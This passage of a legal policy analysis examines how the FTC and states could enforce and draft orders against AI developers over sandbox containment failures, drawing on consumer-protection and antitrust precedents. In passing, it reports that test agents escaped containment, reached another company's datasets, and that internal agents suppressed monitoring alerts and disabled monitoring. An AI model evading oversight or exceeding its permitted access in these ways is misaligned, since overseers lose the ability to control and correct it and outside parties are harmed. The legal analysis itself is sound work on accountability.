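The FTC is also investigating, and in 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for evidence. The subpoenas do not imply a finding against either company. The agency has also stated its view that companies are responsible for what their agents do. If courts agree, a developer could not escape liability by arguing that a model had acted against its instructions. California reaches the same conclusion on different grounds. In its complaint, it rejects the description of the systems as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely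 foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

### How a developer would defend itself

**Vague assurances are puffery**, meaning praise or reassurance so general that no reasonable person would take it as a statement of fact. Courts accept puffery as a defense. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected investors' claims over a health insurer's statements about integrity and compliance because the statements were too generic to rely on. A deception claim based on "We take safety seriously" would almost certainly fail, and one based on "robust monitoring" might fail too.

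The best reply is to sue over statements that records can prove false rather than over adjectives. "Constant oversight" means that someone or something was watching at all times, and logs would show whether that was true. A phrase that is vague in an advertisement can also be more definite in a technical document that explains what the company monitors and how. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the most precise promises carry the most legal risk.

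A developer could argue that its safety statements did not affect anyone's purchase. This defense is stronger than it may look, because someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with homework has probably never thought about OpenAI's research sandboxes. But the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, so the developer would have to rebut that presumption. Business customers are also better witnesses than home users. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to care whether the developer can control its agents, and its purchasing records may show that it asked.

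Nuisance and unfairness claims avoid the problem, because neither depends on what a buyer believed.

**The harm fell on people who were not customers.** OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is a good answer to a developer who argues that consumer protection law does not cover that sort of victim. Neovi ran a website where people could create checks without proving that the bank account was theirs, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. A federal appeals court found Neovi's practice unfair even though the strangers had never dealt with the company. The FTC also treats small businesses as consumers in many cases. The government would still have to show that the injury was substantial, and access to five datasets may not be enough without evidence of wider risk.

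**The conduct has stopped.** Injunctions prevent future harm, so a company can argue that it has already fixed the problem and no injunction is needed. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court held that stopping voluntarily does not end a case, because the company could start again, but that the government must show a real danger of another violation to get an injunction. The FTC must also meet a stricter test to sue directly in federal court. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), an appeals court held that the agency must show that the company is breaking the law or about to, which rules out suits based only on conduct that ended long ago. The FTC can still challenge that conduct in its own administrative process.

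OpenAI's recent record makes this defense difficult. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended the pause on October 1. OpenAI also reported in the fall that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. New safeguards still matter because they may persuade a judge to order less. They are also a natural starting point for settlement terms, since a company can hardly call a safeguard impossible after saying it has adopted it.

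OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has little legal force. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to delay an order against one company until the agency had dealt with its competitors. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in another lawsuit says OpenAI has argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument might trouble a judge if a state asked the court to decide how fast AI should advance. It is much weaker against a claim that a company made false statements about its own testing, because courts routinely decide such claims.

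### What each side can bargain with

The FTC has had less leverage in negotiating orders since 2021. For decades the agency had gone straight to federal court and won repayment of money that companies had taken unlawfully. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about deceptive payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC relied on authorizes injunctions but not repayment, overturning an award of about $1.3 billion.

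The FTC can still get money for consumers, but usually only after it has won an administrative case and then a second case in court. In the second case, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can seek penalties immediately if a company breaks certain rules, such as those on children's online privacy, but a false statement about sandbox security doesn't break any of them. So for a first false statement of this kind, the FTC can threaten a developer with little more than litigation, bad publicity and an injunction.

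This weakens the FTC's bargaining position, although perhaps less in safety cases than in fraud cases, because in safety cases it would mainly want changes in conduct. Still, it can no longer demand a billion dollars and then offer to take less in return for stricter testing terms.

The states still have that option. California's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of about 80 losses of control, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If OpenAI's statements misled a million Californians and each counted as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.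 A judge would be unlikely to impose that much, but OpenAI's lawyers have to plan for the possibility.

Another reason a developer might well accept outside monitoring is to keep years of safety records out of court. California says it does not know the full extent of the incidents, and a lawsuit lets it demand internal records and question employees under oath. Private plaintiffs could then use whatever became public. OpenAI has negotiated with California over safety before. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) recounts the concessions the company made to win approval for its 2025 restructuring.

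The developer also has advantages. It can afford years of litigation, during which the models at issue will become obsolete, and it knows far more than the government about what its systems do. A state with a novel theory also has reasons to settle, because it could lose, and a ruling that public nuisance does not cover AI testing, or that safety frameworks are puffery, would hurt later cases.

### What a settlement can contain

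After a trial, a judge can order only the remedies the law allows for the violations the government has proved. A settlement can go further. The leading case is *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), in which Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city over discrimination in promotions. Cleveland agreed to reserve a number of promotions for minority candidates, whether or not each of them had personally suffered discrimination. The firefighters' union objected that the civil rights statute would not have let a judge order this after a trial. The Supreme Court held that a federal court may approve broader relief in a consent decree than it could have awarded after a trial, because the decree draws its force from the parties' agreement as well as from the law.

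Under the limits the Court set, the decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the case in the complaint, and further the aims of the law behind the claim. It also cannot impose duties on anyone who has not agreed to it. For example, an order against OpenAI could require the company to use only cloud providers that meet a security standard, but it could not directly require the providers to meet it.

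A developer could therefore agree to terms a judge would be unlikely to impose, such as paying for an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models, or halting a training run when monitoring fails. These terms would fit easily within California's complaint, which is about containment and monitoring, but not within the complaints in the eight-state suits over ChatGPT's effects on users. States that want such terms should plead containment failures from the start, or amend their complaints before they negotiate.

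A federal judge reviewing a proposed decree should check that it is lawful, that its terms are clear, that it resolves the claims in the complaint and that it does not result from corruption or collusion. If the decree includes an injunction, the judge must also find that it would not disserve the public interest. The judge does not decide whether the decree is the best one available. An appeals court set out this test in *SEC v. Citigroup* (2014), when it ruled against a trial judge who had refused to approve a $285 million settlement because the bank had admitted nothing and the judge could not tell what had really happened. In 1995 another appeals court had likewise reversed a judge who rejected the Justice Department's 1994 settlement with Microsoft partly because it left out practices that the government had never challenged.

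These are federal decisions, and the pending state cases would follow state law. California's Supreme Court has said that the state's judges may reject an agreed judgment if it is contrary to public policy or rests on a mistaken rule of law, a standard that also leaves the parties a lot of freedom. Light review makes it easier for a willing developer to accept ambitious safety terms, but weak terms are just as easy to approve because a judge who thinks a settlement is too lenient generally cannot demand more.

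## How far an order may reach and how precise it must be

A developer that settles can accept wider terms than a court could impose, but both sides still consider what the government could win at trial when they negotiate. Courts limit how far an imposed order may extend beyond the violation, and they require wording clear enough for a judge to enforce. Safety commitments are more likely to fail the clarity requirement than to exceed the limit on breadth.

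### The law of breadth

The basic test comes from *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should leave the FTC's choice of remedy alone unless it has "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist". The company sold coats under the name Alpacuna, which suggested that they contained vicuna, a rare and expensive fleece. They contained none, and the FTC banned the name. Although the test favors the agency, the company won another hearing because a trade name is a valuable asset and the FTC had apparently not considered whether a label reading "contains no vicuna" would cure the deception.

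Six years later, in *FTC v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court explained why it gives the FTC so much discretion. Ruberoid, a roofing manufacturer, had charged competing customers different prices, which the Clayton Act restricts. The FTC had found differences of 5 percent or more, but it banned all differences between competing customers. The Court upheld the ban because even small differences mattered to those customers, and a 5 percent limit would have left Ruberoid free to discriminate by 4 percent. The Court said the FTC did not have to confine its roadblock to "the narrow lane the transgressor has traveled".

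An order can also restrict conduct that is otherwise lawful. In the 1930s, the makers of lead pigments agreed to divide the country into zones and charge identical prices within each. The FTC banned the conspiracy and also barred each company, even when acting alone, from using zones in a way that systematically matched its competitors' prices. The FTC accepted that a company acting independently could sometimes use zone pricing lawfully. In *FTC v. National Lead Co.* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld the added restriction because the companies had used zones for nearly 25 years to carry out their conspiracy, and the company that started the practice had already broken the antitrust laws. But the Court stressed that the restriction was temporary and narrow. The FTC had said it would lift it once competition returned.

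Before *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), Colgate had run three commercials in which its shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough for a razor to shave it clean. The "sandpaper" was sand on plexiglass, and real sandpaper needed to soak for about 80 minutes. The FTC barred Colgate from faking this kind of proof for any product. The Supreme Court agreed, because a company that had used the same trick in three commercials might well use it to sell something else. Lawyers sometimes cite the case as one in which a single misleading advertisement justified an order covering every product, which slightly understates the facts.

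The outer limit on an order's reach comes from a labor case, *NLRB v. Express Publishing Co.* (1941). A newspaper publisher had refused to bargain with a union, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered it to stop interfering with its employees' rights in any way. The Supreme Court narrowed the order because one violation of a statute does not justify a ban on every possible violation of it. An order can cover other violations only if they resemble the proven one or the company's past conduct suggests they are likely. A judge therefore could not order an AI developer to obey all consumer protection laws just because it had made one false claim.

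### The three factors

The FTC and the appeals courts decide whether a term is reasonably related to the violation by looking at how serious and deliberate the violation was, how easily the company could repeat it with other products, and whether the company has broken the law before. Strong evidence on one factor can make up for weak evidence on another, and the government does not need to show all three.

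The Fourth Circuit case *Telebrands Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2006), for example, concerned the Ab Force, an electronic belt Telebrands sold that made the stomach muscles contract. Its advertisements never expressly promised weight loss, but they showed fit models and mentioned "those fantastic electronic ab belt infomercials on TV", and those infomercials did promise it. Telebrands admitted that the belt did not cause weight loss. An administrative judge ordered the company to have evidence for its claims about health and fitness products. The full Commission extended that duty to claims about the safety, performance or efficacy of any product, and Telebrands challenged the extension.

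The Fourth Circuit upheld the order. It found that the violation was deliberate, and that it was serious because Telebrands had spent more than $4 million on advertising and sold about 747,000 belts. The violation was also easy to repeat, since Telebrands made a practice of imitating popular products and inviting comparisons with them. The court considered these findings sufficient and did not decide whether three earlier consent orders, which Telebrands had signed without admitting anything, counted as past violations.

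The Telebrands order covered claims about the "safety" of any product, which is close to what a regulator would want from an AI developer. But it only forbade the company to make claims without evidence, which the FTC Act already forbids, so it is a weaker precedent for telling a company how to run its laboratory.

In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., cut back a term in an FTC order because it went too far. POM had advertised that its pomegranate products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It promoted one small, favorable heart study without mentioning two later, larger studies that contradicted it. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it publicized a successful sandbox test and left out a later escape.

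The FTC ordered POM to support any future disease claim with at least two randomized, controlled human trials. The D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement of one trial (Holland & Knight, *D.C. Circuit Upholds FTC Ruling on Deceptive Advertising; Rejects First Amendment Challenge*, 2015). It rejected the blanket two-trial requirement on First Amendment grounds because the FTC had not adequately justified it.

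Even the demand for one trial rested on strong evidence. Medical researchers had testified that specialists in the relevant fields require such trials before they accept that a product prevents disease. AI testing has no standard as settled as the clinical trial. A government asking a judge to impose a particular containment test would need experts to explain why lesser tests are inadequate, and other experts would probably disagree.

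The order also bound POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, who had retired and argued that someone else had the final say over the advertisements. The court kept Tupper in the order because he had taken part directly and might return to the industry. An order could bind an AI executive in the same way, but only if the government named the executive in the case and proved enough involvement. Florida has named Altman in its suit.

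### Applying the factors to a false claim about containment

Suppose the government proves that a developer told the public its test agents could not reach the internet, when its logs showed that they had reached it. California's allegations against OpenAI are similar, but no court has ruled on them.

The violation would look serious if the escaped agents could do real damage, and deliberate if the people who approved the statement had seen the logs. It would also be easy to repeat, because a company can attach the same sentence about secure testing to every model it trains. The third factor, a history of past violations, would vary by company. Google and Meta have both settled with the FTC before, but *Telebrands* left open whether such settlements count.

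Coverage of **all models** would be the easiest to justify, because the false claim was about the developer's test environment, which it will probably use for its next model too. *Colgate-Palmolive* supports coverage of "any product" on facts no stronger than these.

An order covering **all safety claims** would be somewhat harder to justify. Claims about how the developer tests, secures, monitors and controls its models resemble the one in the proven violation, because they all describe safeguards that outsiders cannot see. A claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers does not describe such a safeguard, so the resemblance is weaker. *Telebrands* suggests that a court might still allow an order this broad, particularly since it would forbid only false or unsupported claims. But under *Express Publishing*, the government would be wise to have evidence that the developer's habit of overstating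 safety extends beyond claims about its internal safeguards.

**Internal deployment**, the developer's use of its models inside the company, is harder still to reach if the order imposes a duty to isolate or monitor the models that employees use every day. A ban on lying about internal deployment would add little difficulty. If the government had proved only deception, the developer could argue that an accurate statement would fully cure the wrong. The government would have to answer with *National Lead*, which lets an order restrict the means a company used to break the law. That answer is much stronger if the government has also proved that the containment itself was unlawful, as an unfair practice or a public nuisance, and stronger still if the same weak controls govern both tests and everyday internal use.

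**A duty to pause** would be the hardest to justify. A ban on training new models would threaten the developer's main business, and *Jacob Siegel* suggests that a court would ask why a milder remedy would not work. A false statement about a sandbox is only loosely connected to the training of every future model. A court would be far more likely to accept a duty to stop one kind of test while monitoring is down. Like the restriction in *National Lead*, that duty would be temporary and would apply only to the activity that caused the problem.

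These precedents concern the FTC, and a state judge would apply state law. California's Unfair Competition Law gives judges broad power to issue the orders necessary to prevent unfair competition, but a California judge would still want a connection between the remedy and the violation. The ranking by difficulty would therefore probably be much the same.

### Terms that companies accept

These limits matter most when a developer litigates, because no judge checks whether the terms of an FTC settlement are reasonably related to the violation. Settled terms can therefore exceed what a court would allow, as the two-trial requirement shows. Davis Wright Tremaine (2015), a law firm, notes that the requirement had appeared in two dietary supplement cases in 2010, both of which ended in agreed orders, and surprised the industry. A court narrowed the requirement only after POM litigated.

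Companies will therefore probably accept a term that appears in many consent orders, but its frequency is poor evidence that a judge would impose it. A government that wants controls on internal deployment or a duty to pause is more likely to get them in a settlement than from a judge.

Consent does much less to cure a vague term. A company that signed an order can still argue, if the government accuses it of a breach, that nobody could have known what the term required. A judge may have little sympathy for a company that negotiated the wording, but cannot punish it for disobeying an instruction with no clear meaning.

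### Why a duty of "reasonable" security failed

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge issuing an injunction, including one in a consent decree, to state its terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, "and not by referring to the complaint or other document". A company should be able to learn its duties by reading the order. The rule does not directly cover FTC administrative orders or state courts, but state courts have similar requirements, and the Supreme Court has said that the FTC's prohibitions should be "clear and precise".

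In *Colgate-Palmolive*, the Supreme Court accepted terms that were "as specific as the circumstances will permit", and it thought it fair that a company acting close to what an order prohibits should risk violating it. It added that a company in doubt could ask the FTC whether a plan would comply. Under the rules at the time, a company that disclosed all the facts and relied on the answer in good faith was protected until the FTC withdrew the answer. The FTC still takes such requests, which could help a developer that wants to run an unusual test.

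A federal appeals court was much stricter in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The billing manager at LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer against company policy. LimeWire exposed a file of patients' personal information. The FTC found that LabMD's security as a whole was unreasonable and ordered it to set up a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

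The court assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice but still struck down the order. To explain why, it imagined the FTC taking LabMD to court for failing to adopt a security measure, "x". The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable security program includes x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no way to choose between them and cannot find a violation. A judge who ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway would be rewriting the order in the middle of an enforcement hearing. The FTC might then return to demand "y" and "z", and the court would end up managing the company's security.

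*LabMD* is open to criticism because judges and juries decide what is reasonable in negligence cases every day, and the court itself traced the FTC's standard to negligence law. The best defense of the decision is that an order has harsher consequences. At the time, each violation of an FTC order could cost up to $41,484, or that much every day if it continued. A company facing such penalties has a strong claim to know in advance what it must do. Justice Robert Jackson had similarly argued in his *Ruberoid* dissent that even if a statute is vague, the order that applies it does not have to be.

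The ruling binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC administrative order in any circuit where it does business, so almost any frontier developer that litigated could choose the court that issued the ruling. The decision left unsettled how far the FTC's power over data security extends. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment, observes that the judges dealt with that question only briefly and decided the case on the wording of the order.

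This is a problem for AI safety because many safety commitments resemble the term that failed. "Adequate safeguards", "robust monitoring" and "acceptable risk" are open to the same dispute between experts, who agree less about AI safety than about data security. The *LabMD* court said that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. An equivalent order would require an AI developer to close the particular route by which its agents escaped. That order would be enforceable, but the next agent might find a different route.

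### More specific orders, and how they age

In January 2020 Andrew Smith, who then ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, explained that the agency had made its data security orders more specific, partly in response to the *LabMD* ruling.

The FTC's 2019 order against LightYear, which sold software to car dealers as DealerBuilt, shows the difference between a general requirement and a precise one. LightYear had to run a comprehensive security program, but the order also listed safeguards that the program had to include. These included "restricting inbound connections to approved IP addresses" for databases that held personal information, and encrypting Social Security numbers and financial account information. An engineer could check either safeguard in an afternoon, and two experts would have little to disagree about.

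A 2023 order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, was even more detailed. It required employees who used systems holding customer data to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. The method had to be "resistant to phishing attacks" and could not rely on text messages.

These orders were settlements, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on their wording. They also kept the general duty to maintain a security program. If *LabMD* is right, that duty may be hard to enforce by itself, and enforcement would depend mostly on the listed safeguards.

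Specific safeguards go out of date. Login codes sent by text message were once a sensible precaution, but an order that required them in 2010 would have locked a company into a method that the FTC rejected in 2023. Villafranco and deLorimier make this complaint about long orders in general, and one of their proposals would let highly prescriptive terms expire sooner than the rest. AI changes faster than login security. A duty to keep test agents on machines with no internet connection is clear, but it would not stop an agent from escaping through another internal system. It might also prevent the developer from testing how agents behave online, which the developer needs to know before release.

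Some FTC orders from the same period partly solve this problem by letting the company replace a listed login method with an equivalent one if the person in charge of security approves the change in writing and explains why it is at least as secure. This gives the FTC a document to examine and a named person to question. This approach works less well where nobody has established what counts as equivalent, which is often true of AI containment.

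An order could also specify what the developer must do to find weaknesses and leave the choice of safeguard open. For example, it could require an outside team to try to break out of the test environment before each dangerous test, and forbid the test until the developer has fixed whatever the team finds. A judge can tell whether the team made the attempt and whether the developer fixed the weaknesses it found. The duty also keeps up with technology, because a competent team will use current methods. But a poor team may find nothing, so the order would also have to specify who chooses the team and how much access it gets.

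### Copying a safety framework into an order

A government could avoid much of this drafting by ordering a developer to follow its own safety framework. The order could refer to the framework either as it stood on a certain date or "as amended".

If the text is fixed, the government should copy the relevant passages into the order. Only naming the framework would invite an objection under Rule 65(d). In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), the Supreme Court threw out a contempt judgment against a union because the judge had ordered the union to obey an arbitrator's award without explaining what it had to do. Some courts accept a document attached to the order, but copying the passages is safer.

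Vague language stays vague when copied into an order, however. OpenAI's promise to keep risk at "acceptable" levels would be at least as hard to enforce as LabMD's duty of reasonable security. The passages worth copying specify a definite act and a deadline, such as Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports. Copying the rest could even do harm, because it would mislead the public into thinking that a court could enforce those promises.

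A fixed text would also become outdated quickly. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that an order signed in February could have been four versions behind by the summer.

Referring to the framework "as amended" would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because the developer could loosen its legal duties by editing its own document, as it already can under SB 53. The developer would also have even more reason to keep its promises weak. A judge might refuse to enter such a term, because the order would not describe the required acts and nobody could know what it would require a year later.

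A moving reference works well in one kind of term, which forbids a developer to misrepresent whether it is following its current framework. Such a term requires the developer to tell the truth about its compliance with whichever version is in force at the time, without adopting the framework's contents as law. The developer could still weaken the framework, but only openly, and it could not quietly ignore a safeguard it was still advertising.

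For duties to act, an order works better if it combines a fixed minimum with a document that the developer keeps current. The FTC's security orders already work roughly this way. The company writes its own security program and must review and adjust it regularly, while the safeguards listed in the order stay in force whatever the program contains. An AI order could fix a short list of concrete promises and let the developer build on them. The developer would need written approval from the agency, or from the judge under a consent decree, to replace any promise on the list.

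### The First Amendment objection

A developer could also argue that an order violates its freedom of speech. It can waive that argument in a settlement, so the argument matters mainly in settlement negotiations and when a court imposes the order. The argument's strength depends on what the order regulates.

A First Amendment challenge is weak against a ban on false safety claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The challenge is stronger if the order requires more proof than the claim needs, as the FTC's order did in *POM Wonderful*. The court also said that a company without a full clinical trial could still make a health claim if it clearly disclosed the limits of its evidence. A developer should likewise be free to say that a sandbox contained a model during one week of internal testing, if the statement is true and doesn't imply anything more.

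Limits on what a model may output are much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece by Keith Fentonmiller, attacks a policy the FTC proposed in July. Under that policy, a developer would probably commit deception if it steered a model's answers toward goals users did not expect without clearly disclosing it. Fentonmiller argues that this steering is constitutionally protected editing. He relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave video games full protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's choices about what content to present as protected editorial discretion.

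The argument is strong against an order that dictates how a chatbot discusses politics or religion. But Fentonmiller goes too far in calling language models "legally indistinguishable" from video games and social media. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output is protected speech, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot. A narrow ban on giving users instructions for a biological weapon would probably be upheld even if the output is protected. Florida's request that a court restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner is more doubtful, since manner is a large part of expression.

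Duties about security and testing are the safest. A requirement to encrypt model weights, isolate test machines or stop a test when monitoring fails applies regardless of what the model writes. Developers might answer that software is speech, and appeals courts have sometimes agreed. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of those courts upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The same reasoning would cover an order about agents that break into other companies' computers. It might even support a pause in training, although the *Jacob Siegel* problem would remain.

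Reporting duties are less certain because they force a company to speak. Courts usually allow the government to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a company's products, so an order to report when an agent escaped, what it reached and how long monitoring was down should be fairly safe. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. An order to publish a developer's opinion of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge, and such opinions make up much of what safety frameworks promise to publish.

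## Whether an order follows new products and new owners

Even a precisely worded order protects people only while it covers what the company is building and whoever owns it. A 20-year order signed today would probably outlast every AI model now in use and some of the companies that made them. Microsoft's first consent decree ran into this problem in less than three years because it made an exception for "integrated products" without defining the term.

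### How Internet Explorer got past Microsoft's decree

In 1993 Novell, which sold a competing version of DOS, complained to the European competition authorities about Microsoft's contracts with computer manufacturers. Novell said the contracts pushed manufacturers that wanted Windows 3.11 to also take MS-DOS, Microsoft's underlying operating system. Microsoft settled with the American and European authorities in July 1994, and a federal judge entered the American decree in August 1995. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1995) records that Microsoft consented without a trial and without admitting anything.

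The decree barred Microsoft from requiring manufacturers to license any "other product" as a condition of licensing Windows. Microsoft could still bundle Internet Explorer with Windows because a proviso said the ban "shall not be construed to prohibit Microsoft from developing integrated products".

Microsoft had included the first version of its browser in the copies of Windows 95 it sent manufacturers in July 1995. Its licenses required them to install the whole package without removing any feature. Browsers mattered to competition because programmers could write applications for them instead of for Windows, and Netscape Navigator, the main rival to Microsoft's browser, ran on several operating systems. In October 1997 the Justice Department asked Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson to hold Microsoft in contempt of the decree and make it pay $1 million a day.

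Jackson refused in December because he found the term ambiguous. But he also issued a preliminary injunction that barred Microsoft, until the court worked out what the term meant, from making manufacturers "license and preinstall any Microsoft Internet browser software" to get Windows. The injunction was much tighter than the decree because it described the product by what it did and expressly covered successor versions.

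Four days later, Microsoft wrote to the manufacturers that they could keep shipping the full product or ship the current Windows without any of the files in the retail edition of Internet Explorer 3.0. Microsoft warned that this version would not start. It also offered the original Windows 95 from the summer of 1995 without its browser, but that release did not support newer hardware such as large hard drives.

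The Justice Department's *United States' Proposed Findings of Fact*, which give the government's side and not a court's conclusions, explain why the stripped version failed. One of the deleted files contained code that Windows needed, and Microsoft had shipped that file with Windows for a year before Internet Explorer 3.0 existed. Deleting every file that came with Norton Utilities, another company's maintenance program, would also have stopped Windows from starting. Windows already had a tool that removed a user's access to the browser and left almost everything else working.

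Microsoft replied that it had done what the judge ordered. In a memorandum explaining the injunction, Jackson had referred to the "software code" that Microsoft distributed separately as Internet Explorer, and Microsoft removed that code. The phrase came from the Justice Department's own papers, so the government had helped create the loophole. The Justice Department again asked the court to hold Microsoft in contempt (*DOJ Moves to Hold Microsoft in Contempt*, 1997). The two sides settled that dispute in January 1998, when Microsoft agreed to let manufacturers remove the browser's icons (Knapp, *Microsoft Comes to Terms with DOJ*, 1998). The browser's code stayed on the machine, and other programs could still use it.

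In June 1998 a federal appeals court threw out the injunction, partly because Microsoft had received no proper notice of it. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Williams (1998) also rejected both sides' readings of the decree. The government's reading would have outlawed Windows 95, which merged MS-DOS with a graphical interface, even though the decree expressly allowed that product. Microsoft's reading would have let it bundle MS-DOS with Windows 3.11, the practice that had led to the decree.

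Under the test Williams adopted, a product is integrated if it combines functions in a way that gives buyers an advantage they could not get by buying the parts and combining them themselves. Merely putting two disks in one box would fail the test, and so would rigging Windows to crash without the browser. For its combination to pass, Microsoft needed only "a plausible claim that it brings some advantage", not proof that it was better on the whole.

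Microsoft could easily meet that standard. Internet Explorer's code let other programs display web content without opening a separate browser, and version 4 let Windows preview files on the hard drive. In its public defense, Microsoft (1997) compared selling Windows whole to Ford's insistence on Ford engines, and pointed out that computer manufacturers could also install Netscape. Microsoft also maintained that it had planned to put web browsing into Windows as early as 1993 and that the Justice Department knew this before signing the decree. The department had said in 1994 that a broad ban on adding features to Windows would not serve the public interest. These were serious arguments, and Microsoft was right about where the technology was going, whatever its motives, since almost every operating system now comes with a browser.

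The exception was originally narrower. During the negotiations, Microsoft claimed a right to develop integrated products "that provide technological benefits to end users". It later withdrew those words, saying it wanted to avoid vague or subjective criteria, and assured the government that the change was not substantive. Williams declined to read the deletion as making "integrated" meaningless, but the government had still lost the only text that defined the word.

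Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in part, thought the court had made the exception "too safe a harbor". She imagined Microsoft designing Windows to work slightly better with its own patented mouse and then making every manufacturer buy the mouse. She would have weighed the benefits of a combination against the evidence that buyers wanted the two products separately. The majority answered that judges are poorly equipped to evaluate the design of advanced technology and that no court could do this weighing predictably.

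Microsoft (1998) announced that the court had rejected the government's main claim, although the ruling left the facts about Internet Explorer open to reexamination. The government had already filed a much broader antitrust suit. The trial judge in that suit found that Microsoft had illegally tied Windows to Internet Explorer. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit set aside that finding but upheld a separate one that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. By then Internet Explorer had overtaken Netscape.

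An AI order could easily contain the same weakness. Suppose it requires outside testing of every "new model" but exempts "routine updates to existing models". Any developer would ask for that harmless-sounding exemption and could then describe each release as an update. A judge who deferred to the developer's engineers would probably accept the description. The exemption would be much safer if the order tied it to something the agency can measure, such as the amount of additional training, and required the developer to show that an update qualifies.

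### How the Google judgment reached AI

The 2025 final judgment against Google, in the US government's internet search case, covers new products far better. It is not a consent order. Judge Amit Mehta imposed it after finding in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default.

Generative AI hardly came up at the liability trial, and Mehta did not find that Google had monopolized it. By the 2025 remedies hearings, chatbots had become the most likely challengers to Google's search engine, and witnesses testified that Google was paying Samsung to preinstall its Gemini chatbot. Mehta concluded that Google could use the same kind of contract to extend its dominance from search to AI. In 2004, the D.C. Circuit had allowed a remedy against Microsoft to cover technologies that were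 not part of the original violation but could threaten Microsoft's monopoly in a similar way to those that were.

The judgment names four Google products: Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may not make exclusive distribution contracts for any of them, and it may not require a phone maker to take one to get another or to get Google's app store. Its deals for default placement can last no more than a year. Google also may not stop its partners from distributing a competitor's generative AI product. The judgment defines such products by function, as roughly any application, service, feature or tool that uses generative AI, so a competitor's product does not have to look like a search engine to be protected.

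These terms last six years. The government had asked for ten and Google for three. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states in the case filed their own appeal in February, so a higher court could still change the coverage.

Mehta's reasoning would help a government that had proved poor containment in one kind of AI system and wanted an order to cover the next kind too. In Google's case, the method of exclusion connected search and AI. A developer that tests coding agents and scientific agents in the same poorly contained environment would likewise be repeating its method with a new product. The reasoning would help much less with a danger that arises in a different way. For example, a court could not easily extend an order about agents that escaped during hacking tests to cover advice on biological weapons.

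### What Meta's 2026 judgment covers

Meta's settlement with the states over teenagers' use of social media is a consent judgment, and the parties wrote it knowing how quickly apps change. The states alleged that Meta designed its platforms to ensnare young people, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta denied liability. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the parties settled after a trial had begun and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on August 26, 2026. It took effect the next day.

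The State attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) uses "Social Media Platforms" to mean Facebook and Instagram. That wording would exclude a separate Meta chatbot app or a new Meta social network with a different name. A chatbot inside Instagram is harder to classify. The judgment's default limit of two hours a day does not count time spent messaging, so Meta might argue that the time a teenager spends talking to a chatbot in Instagram's messages does not count either.

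Other parts of the judgment define what they cover by function. Meta must stop teenagers from using filters that change a face in ways only surgery or extreme makeup could achieve, whatever the filters are called. The ban excludes ordinary makeup effects and filters that turn the user into an animal or a fictional character. Because this distinction is hard to put into words, the states must send Meta examples within two months of the effective date.

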